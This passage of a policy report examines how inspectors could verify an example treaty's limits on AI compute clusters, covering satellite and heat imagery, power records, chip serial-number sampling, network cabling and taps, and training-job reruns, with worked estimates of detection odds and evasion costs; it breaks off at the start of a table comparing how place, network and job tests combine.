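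The uncertainty is larger when the analyst also has to guess which chips are inside. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. They set aside its northern zone, where the buildings had few cooling towers, and estimated 286 megawatts for four buildings in the other zones. Three seemed to be running, because one image showed vapour above a cooling tower and another showed the coloured ghosting that moving fans leave. Using Huawei's sales figures to infer the chips, they estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000. The example treaty's limit of 100,000 falls inside that range, so images alone couldn't show whether the campus complied.

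Heat images can help show which parts of a site are running. SatVu (2025), a company with a heat-sensing satellite, published one of a large data centre in Texas at 3.5-metre resolution. The site mines bitcoin, and its machines give off heat as AI chips do.

Ordinary satellite images are most useful during construction. In April 2025 the Emirati company Khazna announced that the steel structures of its new data centre in Ajman were complete. FAS checked satellite images and found that the foundations were still unfinished that month.

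### The smallest site a satellite can find

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that satellites reliably reveal data centres down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw about 10 megawatts. The figure comes from one experiment, in which the researcher Joshua Clymer tested a program that looks for data centres in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below, which were 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the program's true limit could be anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the experiment doesn't establish the smallest size anyone could detect, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

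Cooling is a physical reason to expect a limit around there. A site with 10,000 H100s needs cooling towers or a large chiller plant, though the building may cover only 2,000 square metres. Few buildings that small have cooling towers, so the combination stands out. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or a supermarket. A site with 100 fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

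MIRI's similar figure of around 10,000 is a judgement for which its drafters cite no test. Two MIRI researchers, Scher and Thiergart, had earlier been more cautious in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024). They thought a search for secret data centres might work above 50,000 chips, but expected that a state could hide sites of 5,000 chips, each drawing about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes.

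All these figures get worse if somebody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten say nobody can rule out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI says some ordinary Amazon buildings already hold tens of thousands of AI chips without any obvious cooling equipment outside. As of December 3, 2026, its database covers an estimated 46 per cent (range 30 to 79 per cent) of the world's AI computing capacity.

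Whether a site can be detected also depends on how much power it uses, while the treaty counts computing. An Nvidia B200 chip does the work of 2.5 H100s but uses less than 1.5 times the electricity of one H100, so a 10-megawatt site full of B200s holds about 17,500 H100-equivalents. Each new generation of chips lets a state hide more computing in the same building.

Satellites can miss smaller data centres, but this is tolerable for a place rule with a limit of 100,000 chips, because any building over the limit is at least ten times the smallest size that satellites reliably find. The fabric test is more vulnerable. Scher and Thiergart describe a developer that splits 100,000 H100s among 20 data centres of 5,000 each. All 20 could escape detection, even though together they form an illegal cluster.

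They propose tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for buildings. This works well for new chips, but millions are already in use. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates that analysts can trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to an owner. They expect further work to trace most of the rest, which would still leave around a million unaccounted for.

### Electricity and floor plans

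If the state cooperates, inspectors can next ask the electricity company for its records. A data centre usually draws a steady load day and night, but so do smelters, paper mills and the 137 cryptocurrency mines that the US government has identified. A site can also generate its own power, so inspectors would have to look for turbines as well as power lines. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) counts 177 gigawatts of gas capacity that developers plan to build specifically for data centres. FAS reports that aerial photographs in 2025 showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's data centre in Memphis, which had permission for 15, and that the company began removing the extra ones after complaints.

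Inspectors can calculate the maximum number of chips from a building's power supply only if they know the type of chip. North's H100s need about 112 megawatts, at 1.4 kilowatts each. The same supply could run about 56,000 B200s, which count as 140,000 H100-equivalents and would put North over the limit.

The operator then supplies a site plan showing every building inside the agreed boundary, the halls in each building and the racks in each hall. Inspectors can compare the plan with older satellite images. FAS suggests that pictures of the foundations may show how many rows of racks a hall will have. Inspectors can also measure the inside of the buildings and ask about any space the plan leaves out.

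### Counting chips by serial number

With four hosts per rack, North should have 2,500 racks. A small team can count those in a day, but identifying all 80,000 chips would take much longer. Scher and Thiergart propose a register of every chip's owner and location, which inspectors would check by looking for a random sample of the listed chips. They think governments could set this up within a year.

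Inspectors can check whether listed chips are missing by drawing a sample from the register. To verify a limit on size, they also need to find chips that aren't listed, so they should choose racks at random from the floor plan and identify everything in them.

Suppose North's owner secretly replaces some H100s with B200s, one for one. The number of racks stays the same, but North exceeds the limit once a sixth of its chips are B200s. If these fill a sixth of the racks, the chance that 20 randomly chosen racks include none of them is

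(5/6)²⁰ ≈ 2.6 per cent.

Sampling 30 racks reduces the chance of missing a large breach to 0.4 per cent. Small breaches are much harder to find. If one rack in 2,500 contains unlisted chips, a sample of 20 has a 0.8 per cent chance of including it. Sampling therefore suits a limit of 100,000 chips, while a limit of 16 would require a complete count.

Software on each host can report its chips' serial numbers, but the operator controls the software. The chips sit under heat sinks, so a technician would have to switch off and open a few of the chosen hosts to let the inspectors compare the labels. The manufacturer's sales records provide another check. Serial numbers also stop an owner from showing inspectors the same hosts at North on Monday and at South a week later.

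To keep the count valid between visits, inspectors can put cameras on the doors and loading docks. North would need 20,000 more H100s to reach the limit. At about 130 kilograms per host, that is 325 tonnes of equipment, which a camera at the dock would probably record. Scher and Thiergart cite the 1991 START nuclear treaty, under which inspectors kept a permanent watch at the gates of missile plants. Scher and Thiergart would also put cameras inside, pointed at the chips, to show whether anyone adds, removes or modifies them.

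Seals suit things that nobody should need to touch, such as the door of an empty hall or the unused end of a fibre. They are less useful on working racks, because technicians would keep breaking them to replace failed parts.

### Cables, switches and fibre

For the fabric test, inspectors still need the chip count, but they must also find out what the network connects. They would start with the cabling plan, which shows the port at each end of every cable.

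The plan for a large hall would cover hundreds of thousands of links. *An Information-Geometric Framework for OCS-Reconfigurable Interconnect Topology in Large-Scale AI Clusters* (2026) describes a common three-level design in which a full-speed network has three links for every port it serves, one to the port itself and two between switches. With this design, the rental hall's 120,000 chips would need about 360,000 links and some 4,700 switches with 128 ports each. *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (2026) likewise describes hundreds of thousands of fragile optical cables in a modern training cluster.

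An inventory of switches and optical modules makes the task manageable. Optical modules turn electrical signals into light, and manufacturers sell different types for different distances. A module with a range of 500 metres can join North's two halls but can't reach South, so inspectors can concentrate on the few long-distance modules. They should also check switches outside a single building, because the building may be part of a larger cluster. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes a 150-megawatt data centre with three levels of switches that is one part of a one-gigawatt cluster.

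Inspectors could then compare the plan with what the machines report. *Topology-Aware Data Movement for Disaggregated GPU Inference* (2026) describes software that uses standard commands to list which chips in a host have direct links and the speed of those links. An engineer could run the same commands on sampled hosts while inspectors watch.

The switch settings show which links are in use, but an operator can change them in seconds. Some networks also contain optical circuit switches, which redirect light from one fibre to another and so can change which hosts are connected within seconds, without anyone moving a cable. If the treaty counts any link the operator could activate within 30 days, inspectors can count every connection such a switch allows. They would then have little need to see the settings, which are among the most sensitive information in the building.

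The fibre that leaves the building deserves the closest attention. It usually passes through a few ducts, where inspectors can list each fibre, its owner and the equipment at its end. They can measure how far an unused fibre runs with an instrument that sends a pulse of light down it and times the reflections. A link as long as the one from North to South needs an amplifier about every 80 kilometres, or roughly ten in all, and the owner has a lease with the company that maintains them.

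Finally, inspectors can place a meter where the fibre leaves and record how much data passes, without reading it. The March run, with a trillion-parameter model and an exchange every ten seconds, averages 1.6 terabits a second in each direction. Answering users' questions in text takes far less. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a group of 128 H100s doing this receives at most 85 kilobytes a second, which comes to about 0.4 gigabits a second for all of North. The meter would easily distinguish this from training. But if the campuses exchanged updates every 50 steps in 4-bit numbers, the average would fall to 8 gigabits a second, which routine file copying between the sites could hide.

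### Proving that there is no link

An inspector can prove that two hosts are linked by asking the operator to send data from one to the other and measuring the speed. One successful test is enough, because the operator can't fake a fast connection that doesn't exist.

A failed test proves much less, because the operator may have disabled a port or unplugged a cable that morning. A hall also contains many links that are dead for innocent reasons. *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* explains that dust on a connector can make a link unreliable, and that operators disable such links to protect the rest of the network. To show that no link exists, inspectors would have to check every cable, as well as the separate networks that hosts use for storage and management, because one missed pair of fibres could carry more data than the whole connection between North and South.

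Scher and Thiergart warn that a group of chips might also take part in distributed training without cables, using a hidden radio as fast as a 5G phone. They suggest putting each group in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. That might be practical for a hundred chips, but enclosing each half of the rental hall would be a major building project.

The operator can make it easier to prove that two clusters are separate by leaving fewer places where a link could be hidden. If the owner of the rental hall splits its fabric into two halves of 60,000 chips each, it could put an empty aisle between them, with no cable trays overhead or under the floor. Inspectors would then check the aisle and put cameras on it, rather than trace 360,000 links. The two halves would also need separate storage and management networks, or a meter on any connection they share.

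People may notice violations that instruments miss. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) recommend whistleblower programmes and staff interviews, which need little new technology. They caution that the results depend on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. A secret 900-kilometre fibre involves construction crews, landowners and a telephone company, but one technician can run a cable across an aisle at night. Inside buildings, inspectors therefore have to rely on cameras.

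The treaty could put the burden of proof on the operator, because the operator knows its own network and can redesign it. Chips in one building, or on campuses connected by fibre, would count as linked until the operator demonstrated a separation that inspectors could check.

### What a state would want to hide

A place rule requires the inspected state to reveal its sites' layout, their power supply and the number and type of chips, from which a rival can work out how much computing power the state has. Serial numbers can be more embarrassing, because they may show that a company bought smuggled chips and through whom. The fabric test exposes more, since a cabling plan contains engineering knowledge that was expensive to develop, switch settings can identify customers, and a map of the fibre routes would be useful to a saboteur.

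The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with similar worries through managed access. When another member demands a short-notice inspection, the inspected state can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and displays, and log off computers. It can also have the inspectors choose a number or percentage of buildings at random instead of seeing them all. If it denies full access to something, it has to make every reasonable effort to show by other means that the object or building has nothing to do with the suspected violation.

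Most of this would also apply to a data centre. The operator could turn off screens and cover customers' names on the racks while inspectors choose which racks to open. Inspectors could read the cabling plan on site without taking a copy. To protect its suppliers, a state could submit serial numbers in a coded form that lets inspectors detect duplicates without learning where each chip was sold. Inspectors could then no longer check the serial numbers against sales records.

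The convention's timetable would work better for detecting the removal of hosts than the unplugging of cables. The inspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team reaches the country, and it can then take up to 108 hours to let the team into the site. It has to record the vehicles that leave the site, starting 12 hours after the team arrives. That record would probably show trucks carrying hundreds of tonnes of hosts, but an engineer can unplug a fibre long before the inspectors get in. The fabric test therefore needs the cameras and traffic meters to be in place before anyone suspects a violation.

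A demand for such an inspection is also an accusation, and no member made one in the convention's first 25 years. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons from 2011 until February 2026, avoided this problem by letting each country make up to 18 inspections a year without giving a reason. Ten could be at bases for missiles, submarines and bombers, and eight at other places, such as storage sites. At a missile base, the hosts declared how many warheads each missile carried, and the inspectors chose one missile to check. The hosts could cover the warheads as long as the inspectors could still count them. Every missile and bomber also had a unique identifier that inspectors could read.

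The size of a quota has to match the number of sites. With 18 visits a year, inspectors could see each of the example fleet's three sites every two months. A low limit on cluster size would make far more sites subject to inspection. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide above 0.1 megawatts, which is enough power for about 100 H100s. If only 1,000 of them held AI chips, 18 visits a year would reach each one about every 55 years.

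Inspection quotas also depend on continued cooperation. New START inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Satellite monitoring continued, which is a good reason to keep collecting remote evidence even where inspectors have full access.

### What to collect at each site

The example treaty's inspectors would need different evidence at each site, because they would be trying to prove different things.

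- At North, they have to show that the count is no higher than 100,000. They need a plan with both halls on it, a count of 2,500 racks, at least 20 racks chosen at random, and cameras on the loading docks. For the fabric test, one speed test proves that the two halls are linked. They also need a list of every fibre that leaves the campus.
- At South, they need the same kind of chip count, for 1,875 racks and a supply of about 84 megawatts. The important evidence for the fabric test is the fibre to North: the lease, the equipment at both ends and a meter on the traffic. If the owner says it has given up the link, inspectors should see that the equipment at one end has gone, and seal the fibre.
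- At the rental hall, they have to show that the count is above 100,000. Once they have confirmed more than 3,125 full racks of H100s in the building, the place test is finished. The fabric test also needs proof that the chips share one network, which the switch inventory and a few speed tests between distant rows can provide. The tenants' names and software partitions don't matter for either count, so the owner can keep them covered.

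If the owner of the rental hall then splits the network fabric to comply, the inspectors go from having to prove that the parts are linked to having to prove that they are not. They also have to keep checking that the parts are still separate.

Inspectors should repeat a check more often the faster the operator could undo what they saw. The intervals in the table are rough estimates based on that speed.

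| Evidence | What it proves | Intrusiveness | How long it stays valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and heat images | A large data centre exists and seems to be running; its rough size | Very low; no access needed | About a month during construction, longer afterwards |
| Power records and turbine count | The most chips of a known type that the site can run | Low | Until the supply or the type of chip changes |
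| Site plan | Which halls a place rule adds together | Low to medium | Up to a year, with regular images |
| Rack count and random serial-number check | The number and type of chips, within a known margin of error | Medium; reveals capacity and perhaps suppliers | Weeks, or up to a year with cameras on the doors |
| Cameras and seals | No large number of hosts has entered or left | Medium, but continuous | Only while they work without a gap |
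| Speed test between two hosts | A link exists | Low | Until someone removes the link |
| Cabling plan and switch inventory | The largest cluster that the declared equipment can form | High; reveals the network's design | Days to weeks |
| Switch settings | Which links are on at that moment | High; may reveal customers | Seconds |
| Inspection of outgoing fibre | Which other sites the declared fibre can reach | High; reveals routes that a saboteur could use | Weeks, longer with seals |
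| Traffic meter at the boundary | How much data crossed the metered links | Medium if it records only volume | Only for the period it measured |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | A hidden hall or link may exist | Medium to high for staff | Until the site or its staff change |

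## Inspecting jobs

Inspectors can count the 120,000 chips in the rental hall on any day. To show that 110,000 of them worked on one job for a week in June, they need evidence from that week, because two jobs of 55,000 chips each would use the same racks, cables and switches. Most of the useful records come from the operator's own computers, so inspectors have to know what each kind of record proves and whether the operator could have faked it.

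### Scheduler records

Inspectors would naturally start with the scheduler's log, where the June job should appear as one entry with 13,750 hosts and 168 hours. Operators already keep such logs for billing and repairs, so collecting them would take almost no extra work.

But the operator writes the log alone and can change it. As a partial remedy, the operator could send inspectors a cryptographic hash of the log every hour. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file. Nobody can work back from the hash to the file, and changing a single letter of the file produces a completely different hash. If the operator later hands over the log, inspectors can recalculate the hash and check whether it matches the one they received. The operator then can't rewrite June's entries in July without being detected, although it could still have entered false ones in June.

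To find false entries, inspectors can check whether the declared jobs account for the chips' time. Scher and Thiergart describe a registry of chip activity that inspectors verify until the unverified chip-hours are too few for a violation. The rental hall has 2.88 million chip-hours a day, and a job that averages more than 100,000 chips over 24 hours needs more than 2.4 million. If inspectors can confirm that 480,000 chip-hours went to unrelated work, equivalent to 20,000 chips running all day, no illegal job can have run entirely in the hall. To rule out a job spread over all three sites of the example fleet, inspectors would have to confirm 3.84 million of the fleet's 6.24 million chip-hours.

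Confirming them is difficult because the same job can take more or less time. Baker and colleagues suggest this calculation:

**chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation)**

A declared job of 10^25 operations takes about 7 million H100-hours at 40 per cent utilisation, but only 5.6 million at 50 per cent. An operator that achieved 50 per cent and claimed 40 would have 1.4 million chip-hours left for undeclared work, enough to run 58,000 chips for a day. Baker and colleagues would therefore assume a high utilisation and make the operator explain any shortfall. An operator could also hide chip-hours by claiming to have run the same work twice, or by declaring a program full of calculations that it never performed.

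### Power and chip activity

Measurements of the chips can show whether they were training at all. A chip that serves users performs only forward passes, so it uses power differently from one that is training. Three experiments from 2026 tested how well this difference distinguishes training from serving users.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, built a classifier to recognise AI training from nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, including power, temperature and memory use. They took each reading once a second while running 162 different programs. Over five rounds, they disguised training as other work and retrained the classifier on the disguises. The classifier did worst on new disguises designed by someone who knew how it worked. Disguises that spread training over several chips hardly ever succeeded, but the largest machine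 in the tests had eight chips.

The operator's software reads these counters, so the operator could invent the readings or replay old ones from a permitted job. The results hold only if the chips have protected hardware that prevents this.

*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) describes a way to identify what a chip is doing from its power draw, without relying on the operator's software. A current probe clamped around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 took ten million samples a second. Parameter updates are the easiest part of training to recognise, because memory speed limits them and the chip briefly draws less power. An operator can't forge what an inspector's probe measures without changing what the chip does. However, the method requires access to the hardware and probably a permanent presence on site, and nobody knows yet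 how well the results carry over to other chips.

A single power meter for a whole site would be much easier to install. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for the rhythm that training creates in power use as thousands of chips compute together, then draw less while they exchange results. They adapted a sonar method for tracking a wandering signal, because the rhythm drifts as chips slow down or heat up. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second.

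| | Chip counters | Probe on one chip | Meter for a site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | Rahman and Tajdari | Gargiulo and Kulp | Kimpson and colleagues |
| Data | 1,404 runs on nine GPU models | 930 ordinary and 680 disguised recordings, five seconds each | Simulated power of a data centre |
| Result without disguise | 98.2% correct | 97% correct | At least 96% of training detected, with 1% false alarms |
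| Detection of the hardest disguise | 43–87% | 48–88%, or at least 98% with an extra rule | 27% of five-minute periods; 87% of runs within a day |
| Could the operator forge it alone? | Yes, without protected hardware | Not in software | Not in software |

Disguising a training run slowed it by 28 to 69 per cent in Gargiulo and Kulp's tests. Kimpson and colleagues found that the disguise that worked best against the site meter needed 93 per cent more computing to train an equally good model, which would stretch the March run from 21 days to about 40. They tested a model with only 30 million parameters, so the figure may be different for a large one. An operator could also install batteries that smooth the site's power use, perhaps to help the electricity grid. Inspectors would then need a meter between the batteries and the chips.

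As tested, the site meter also doesn't cover the example fleet's March run. Kimpson and colleagues searched for rhythms of between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second, but the March run takes ten seconds per step, or 0.1 cycles a second. Inspectors would have to extend the search to slower rhythms and test it again. Kimpson and colleagues also didn't test training without a common rhythm, such as Decoupled DiLoCo.

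None of these methods measures the size of a job. Kimpson and colleagues point out that a site may be allowed some training, and that their detector can't determine a run's size or which of several runs it has detected. One job on 110,000 chips might produce one rhythm, while two jobs on 55,000 chips each might produce two, but the study didn't test whether a meter could reliably tell them apart. A classifier could also mistake the generators in reinforcement learning for chips that serve users, which might hide 100,000 chips of a 110,000-chip job. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* adds that training and serving may become harder to tell apart as their methods converge.

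### Traffic between hosts

Network flow records give more direct evidence of whether chips worked together. Each record lists which host sent data to which other host, when, and how much, but not the content. For June, inspectors would expect regular bursts of traffic linking all 13,750 hosts, directly or through other hosts. If the tenant were running 110 separate trials instead, the records would show 110 groups of hosts with little traffic between groups.

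Switches can produce flow records automatically, but the operator controls the switches and could delete or invent entries. Inspectors can get an independent record with a network tap, a device that copies the data passing through a cable. On an optical fibre, the tap can be a passive splitter, which diverts part of the light to the inspectors' equipment.

Inspectors could estimate the size of a large job by tapping a random sample of hosts. If they tapped 100 of the rental hall's 15,000 hosts in June, about 92 should belong to the large job. With the usual margin of error, the job would have between about 103,000 and 117,000 chips, which is over the limit. But the operator could run a secret job on the hosts without taps. Baker and colleagues would therefore tap every chip, or at least every server, and record random samples of the data. Recording everything would be impractical, since the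 eight ports of one H100 host could fill a one-terabyte drive in 2.5 seconds.

Flow records can also help separate training from serving. In experiments with AI chips, MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* found that bandwidth limits distinguish the two using only traffic metadata, not content. The section on the combined treaty text covers such limits.

### Saved states of the model

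Inspectors can use the checkpoints that developers save during training to test whether the run took place as declared. Baker and colleagues describe the procedure, which builds on earlier research called proof-of-learning:

1. The operator keeps the checkpoints, the training program and the data, and gives inspectors a hash of each checkpoint when it saves it.
2. Inspectors choose two neighbouring checkpoints at random.
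3. A secure computer starts from the earlier one, runs the declared program on the declared data, and compares the result with the later one.

Suppose the March run saves a checkpoint every hour. Each hour contains about 2 × 10^23 operations, which would take 1,000 H100s 140 hours to repeat. Inspectors could repeat only a few of the 504 hours, but the operator wouldn't know in advance which ones.

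The hashes also establish when each checkpoint existed, so inspectors can estimate how many chips were used. At 40 per cent utilisation, 2 × 10^23 operations in an hour require 140,000 H100s. The operator could fit that hour's work into a legal cluster only by claiming utilisation above 56 per cent, which is higher than the usual range. The checkpoints don't show which chips did the work or where they were.

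An operator acting alone could try to create a false training history, for example by joining pieces of different runs or by writing a "training" program that copies in parameters prepared beforehand. Inspectors can make this harder by setting the model's random starting parameters and the order of the data. They can also check whether each checkpoint has memorised the data it supposedly saw last, as real models tend to. Researchers have done only limited tests of these defences. Setting the data order in advance also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, because the model generates its data during training.

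### Taps and reruns, step by step

Network taps and reruns are stronger together, because the taps record what went in and out before the operator knows what inspectors will ask for. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a version for the edge of a data centre:

1. Inspectors make sure that every cable to the outside world passes through a monitored device.
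2. The device calculates hashes of all the data that enters or leaves and sends only the hashes to the inspectors, who record the time.
3. The operator stores the data itself, along with whatever is needed to repeat the calculations.
4. Inspectors later choose some of the hashes at random, and the operator has to deliver the matching data to a secure facility.
5. Computers there check that the data matches the hashes, repeat the declared calculation on the recorded inputs and compare the outputs.

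The operator can't prepare a false record alone, because the hashes fix the data as it passes. If a fraction *p* of the records is false, *k* random checks will find at least one with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, however much data the site handles. With 3,200 checks, inspectors have a 96 per cent chance of catching an operator that misreports one record in a thousand. If one in a hundred is false, 300 checks give about the same chance.

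The design is meant to stop an operator from getting the results of secret work out of the building. A cluster limit restricts the job itself, so a job on 110,000 chips breaks the example treaty even if the model never leaves the hall. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that taps at the edge don't directly prevent secret work inside, and they leave taps on the internal network to a later paper. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya estimates that taps at the edge would cost less than 0.01 per cent of the data centre's price, but expects that internal taps would have to be phased in. Inspecting the June job would require internal taps, because all of its traffic stays inside one building.

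### Why honest reruns can differ

A rerun may give a slightly different result even if the operator is honest, because computers round numbers and the result can depend on the order in which they add them. In one common 16-bit format, the next number above 2,048 is 2,050. If a chip adds 1 to 2,048, it rounds the answer back to 2,048, and adding another 1 has no effect either. But if it adds the two 1s together first, it gets 2,050. A GPU splits large sums among many small processors, which can finish in a different order on each run.

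Other differences come from random numbers in the program, the other requests that a chip processes at the same time, and the type of chip. Inspectors could accept small discrepancies, but an operator can hide information in any discrepancy they accept. Cankaya and colleagues estimate the hidden capacity at about 0.1 bits for each token that a model writes. If North's 80,000 chips each wrote 2,000 tokens a second, they could leak 16 megabits a second. Sending one update of a trillion-parameter model at that speed would take almost three days, even in 4-bit numbers. That is too slow for the March run, but it might be enough to merge models trained separately.

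Exact reruns seem possible for serving. Baker and colleagues recommend recording the random numbers and the grouping of requests, and using whole-number arithmetic, in which the order of addition doesn't matter. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* shows that common serving software already gives repeatable results if the operator logs the right information and the software avoids certain operations. Its method can also reproduce the results in software, without identical chips.

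The evidence is thinner for training. Google trained its first Gemini model on fully repeatable infrastructure, and Baker and colleagues cite experiments in which random differences were small compared with the signs of cheating. An inspector who reruns an hour of the March run also has to reproduce the contributions of thousands of chips in the right order, or accept a tolerance that covers the difference.

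### How ready the methods are

Baker and colleagues propose six independent layers of verification. Three rely on people, through whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies. The other three observe what the chips do:

| Layer | How it works | Can existing chips use it? | Main problem in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chip signs a certificate of the program and data it ran | Only if their security is good enough | Operators or manufacturers may be able to defeat the features |
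| Network taps | Separate devices sample the data between chips and compare it with the declared work | Yes between servers; links between chips need new hardware | Nobody can yet prove from the traffic that a cluster ran only the declared program |
| Physical sensors | Inspectors compare power and other measurements with what the declared jobs should need | Yes | Estimates of how much computing a measurement represents are imprecise |

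Monitoring built into the chips would give the clearest view, but Baker and colleagues call the record of hardware security "mixed at best". Replacing four million H100s with more secure chips would cost about $120 billion at the price they use. For existing data centres they prefer separate devices, although precise measurements might require one for every chip.

MIRI reports that two groups, Ulyssean and Amodo, have since built prototype taps. Amodo's *Network Traffic Hashing* measures how fast ordinary processors and specialised network cards can calculate the hashes. Cankaya and colleagues haven't yet validated their device, but they expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

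Progress is still slow. Taps with reruns require 17 engineering tasks, of which only four were active when Amodo assessed them, according to *Fides*, an open-source test version of such a tap. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David, in Somerville 2026) concludes that the technical tools aren't ready to use. A treaty that paused training today would probably have to shut data centres down and rely on inspectors and satellites.

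Much of the current work also addresses an easier problem than the example treaty's. *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) describes growing interest in proving that chips only serve approved models. The example treaty allows training on up to 100,000 chips, so its inspectors would have to tell legal training jobs from illegal ones.

### What the evidence gives away

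Better evidence about a job also exposes more confidential information. Scheduler logs show how a company divides its chips among projects and customers, and flow records show how it arranges a training run. A checkpoint contains the model's weights, the trained parameters, so anyone who copies it has the model. Those weights may have cost billions of dollars to produce. To rerun a job, inspectors would also need the training program, the data and sometimes customers' private messages. Few governments would let a rival's inspectors take this material away.

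Hashes solve part of the problem by giving inspectors a binding record they cannot read. But checking an entry still requires someone to run the calculation on the real data.

Baker and colleagues suggest a small sealed cluster for this. The inspectors supply the computers, secure them and run the tests, so they can trust the answer. The inspected side controls the room around the cluster, searches people as they leave and blocks radio signals, so only the agreed result gets out. Scher and Thiergart call a data centre that every party trusts "a tall order". *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* describes two ways to divide control. The operator can rerun the work inside an enclosure that inspectors control, or inspectors can rerun it inside one that the operator controls. The paper only outlines plans for a prototype.

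Another option is zero-knowledge proofs, which let the operator prove mathematically that a calculation gave the stated result without revealing the data. They would not require a sealed room. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* prefers reruns on computers cut off from any network, and treats zero-knowledge proofs as a fallback if the technology matures.

The monitoring equipment could itself be used for spying. Baker and colleagues propose that the parties agree on a simple, public design, perhaps develop it together, and take apart a random sample of the devices. Cankaya and colleagues try to avoid any processor that both sides have to trust. In their design, an optical splitter gives the operator a copy of everything sent to the inspectors, so the operator can confirm that they receive only hashes. Both sides contribute to the device's random numbers,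 so neither can hide a message in them.

A further problem is that some AI companies promise certain customers not to store their messages. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping records for only a few days, storing a random sample, or letting large customers keep their own records. Storing the data would add only about 0.01 per cent to the cost of processing it.

Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* identifies getting all parties to trust the rerun machines as the most critical obstacle to inspecting jobs with taps and reruns. The company proposes restricting traffic instead, so that inspectors wouldn't need to see any weights or messages, but it concedes that taps with reruns could give stronger guarantees.

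### Watching every site and matching the records

Unlike a count of racks or long cables, the job test needs monitors that run continuously at every declared site, because a job may leave no trace in the hardware. If the treaty averages chip use over 24 hours, a single job on all 260,000 chips of the example fleet would exceed the limit in a little over nine hours. A job at the rental hall alone would take 20 hours. If the monitors at every site a job uses fail for longer than the job needs to exceed the limit, they could miss the entire violation.

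The March run also requires inspectors to match records from two places, since each site's records by themselves show a legal job. Inspectors could compare them in this order:

1. The scheduler logs should show jobs at both sites with nearly the same start, stop and interruption times.
2. The taps should show the same data leaving one site and reaching the other about 4.5 milliseconds later. The devices need synchronised clocks and have to calculate the hashes in the same way.
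3. Checkpoints saved just after an exchange should contain the same parameters at both sites.

An honest operator's records would match easily, but a dishonest operator could give the jobs different names and start them an hour apart. It could also change one unimportant parameter in South's checkpoints, which would give them completely different hashes.

Deceiving inspectors is much harder if the work is rerun. South's parameters depend on both its own data and the updates from North. If the operator declares that South is training alone, a rerun with only South's data will give different parameters from the ones South produced. To get a match, the operator has to supply the updates that arrived over the fibre, and the tap's hashes show when they arrived. Inspectors can then look for the same data in North's outgoing records.

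This works even if the sites exchange compressed updates every 50 steps, which a traffic meter could miss. With hashed records, inspectors can demand the contents of a random sample and see what the sites sent each other. If South were an undeclared site, North's updates would have no matching record at the other end. Inspectors would know that North had a partner, but they would still have to find it and count its chips.

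## Combining the three tests in one treaty text

A treaty that uses more than one test has to specify how they combine. The 2023 US executive order (Federal Register, 2023) joined two of them with "and", so chips counted together only if they shared both a data centre and a fast network. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues joins all three with "or", so chips count together if they share a place, a fast network or a job.

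### What "and" and "or" do

Adding a test with "and" can only make clusters smaller. Two chips must pass every test to count together, so an extra test can remove links between chips but not create them. If the test is added with "or" instead, it gives chips another way to count together, so clusters can only get larger.

The choice between "and" and "or" also changes what each side has to prove. Under "and", an inspector who alleges a breach has to prove every condition, and an operator can comply by failing whichever condition is easiest to fail. The owner of the rental hall could comply by removing the cables between its two halves, while leaving all 120,000 chips in the building. Under "or", the inspector needs to prove only one condition, so a rack count at the rental hall would be enough. An operator that wants two groups of chips to count separately then has to show that they share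 no place, no fast network and no job.

The executive order only required reports, while Scher and colleagues wanted a prohibition that would be hard to evade by training one model on several small sets of chips.

Their "or" doesn't settle whether chips can be linked through a chain of different conditions. Suppose four halls in four cities hold 50,000 chips each, and one developer rents 20,000 chips in every hall for a single job. The job uses 80,000 chips and each hall holds 50,000, so the job and the halls are all below the example treaty's limit of 100,000. But if the conditions can be chained, the job links the four rented blocks, each building links its block to the other tenants' chips, and all 200,000 chips form one illegal cluster. Drafters can avoid this by applying each test separately and comparing the largest result with the limit.

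### The fleet under each combination

The table applies the main combinations to the example fleet. "Place" means a campus. "Network" includes the leased fibre and any other private link that the operator could activate within 30 days. "Job" means chips that exchange data at least once an hour, averaged over 24 hours. A site is wrongly included if it is in breach during a week when no job there uses more than 100,000 chips. In the last two rows, chips on one campus or private network count together unless the state proves that they are separate.

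| Rule | Largest clusters | In breach | Wrongly included | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
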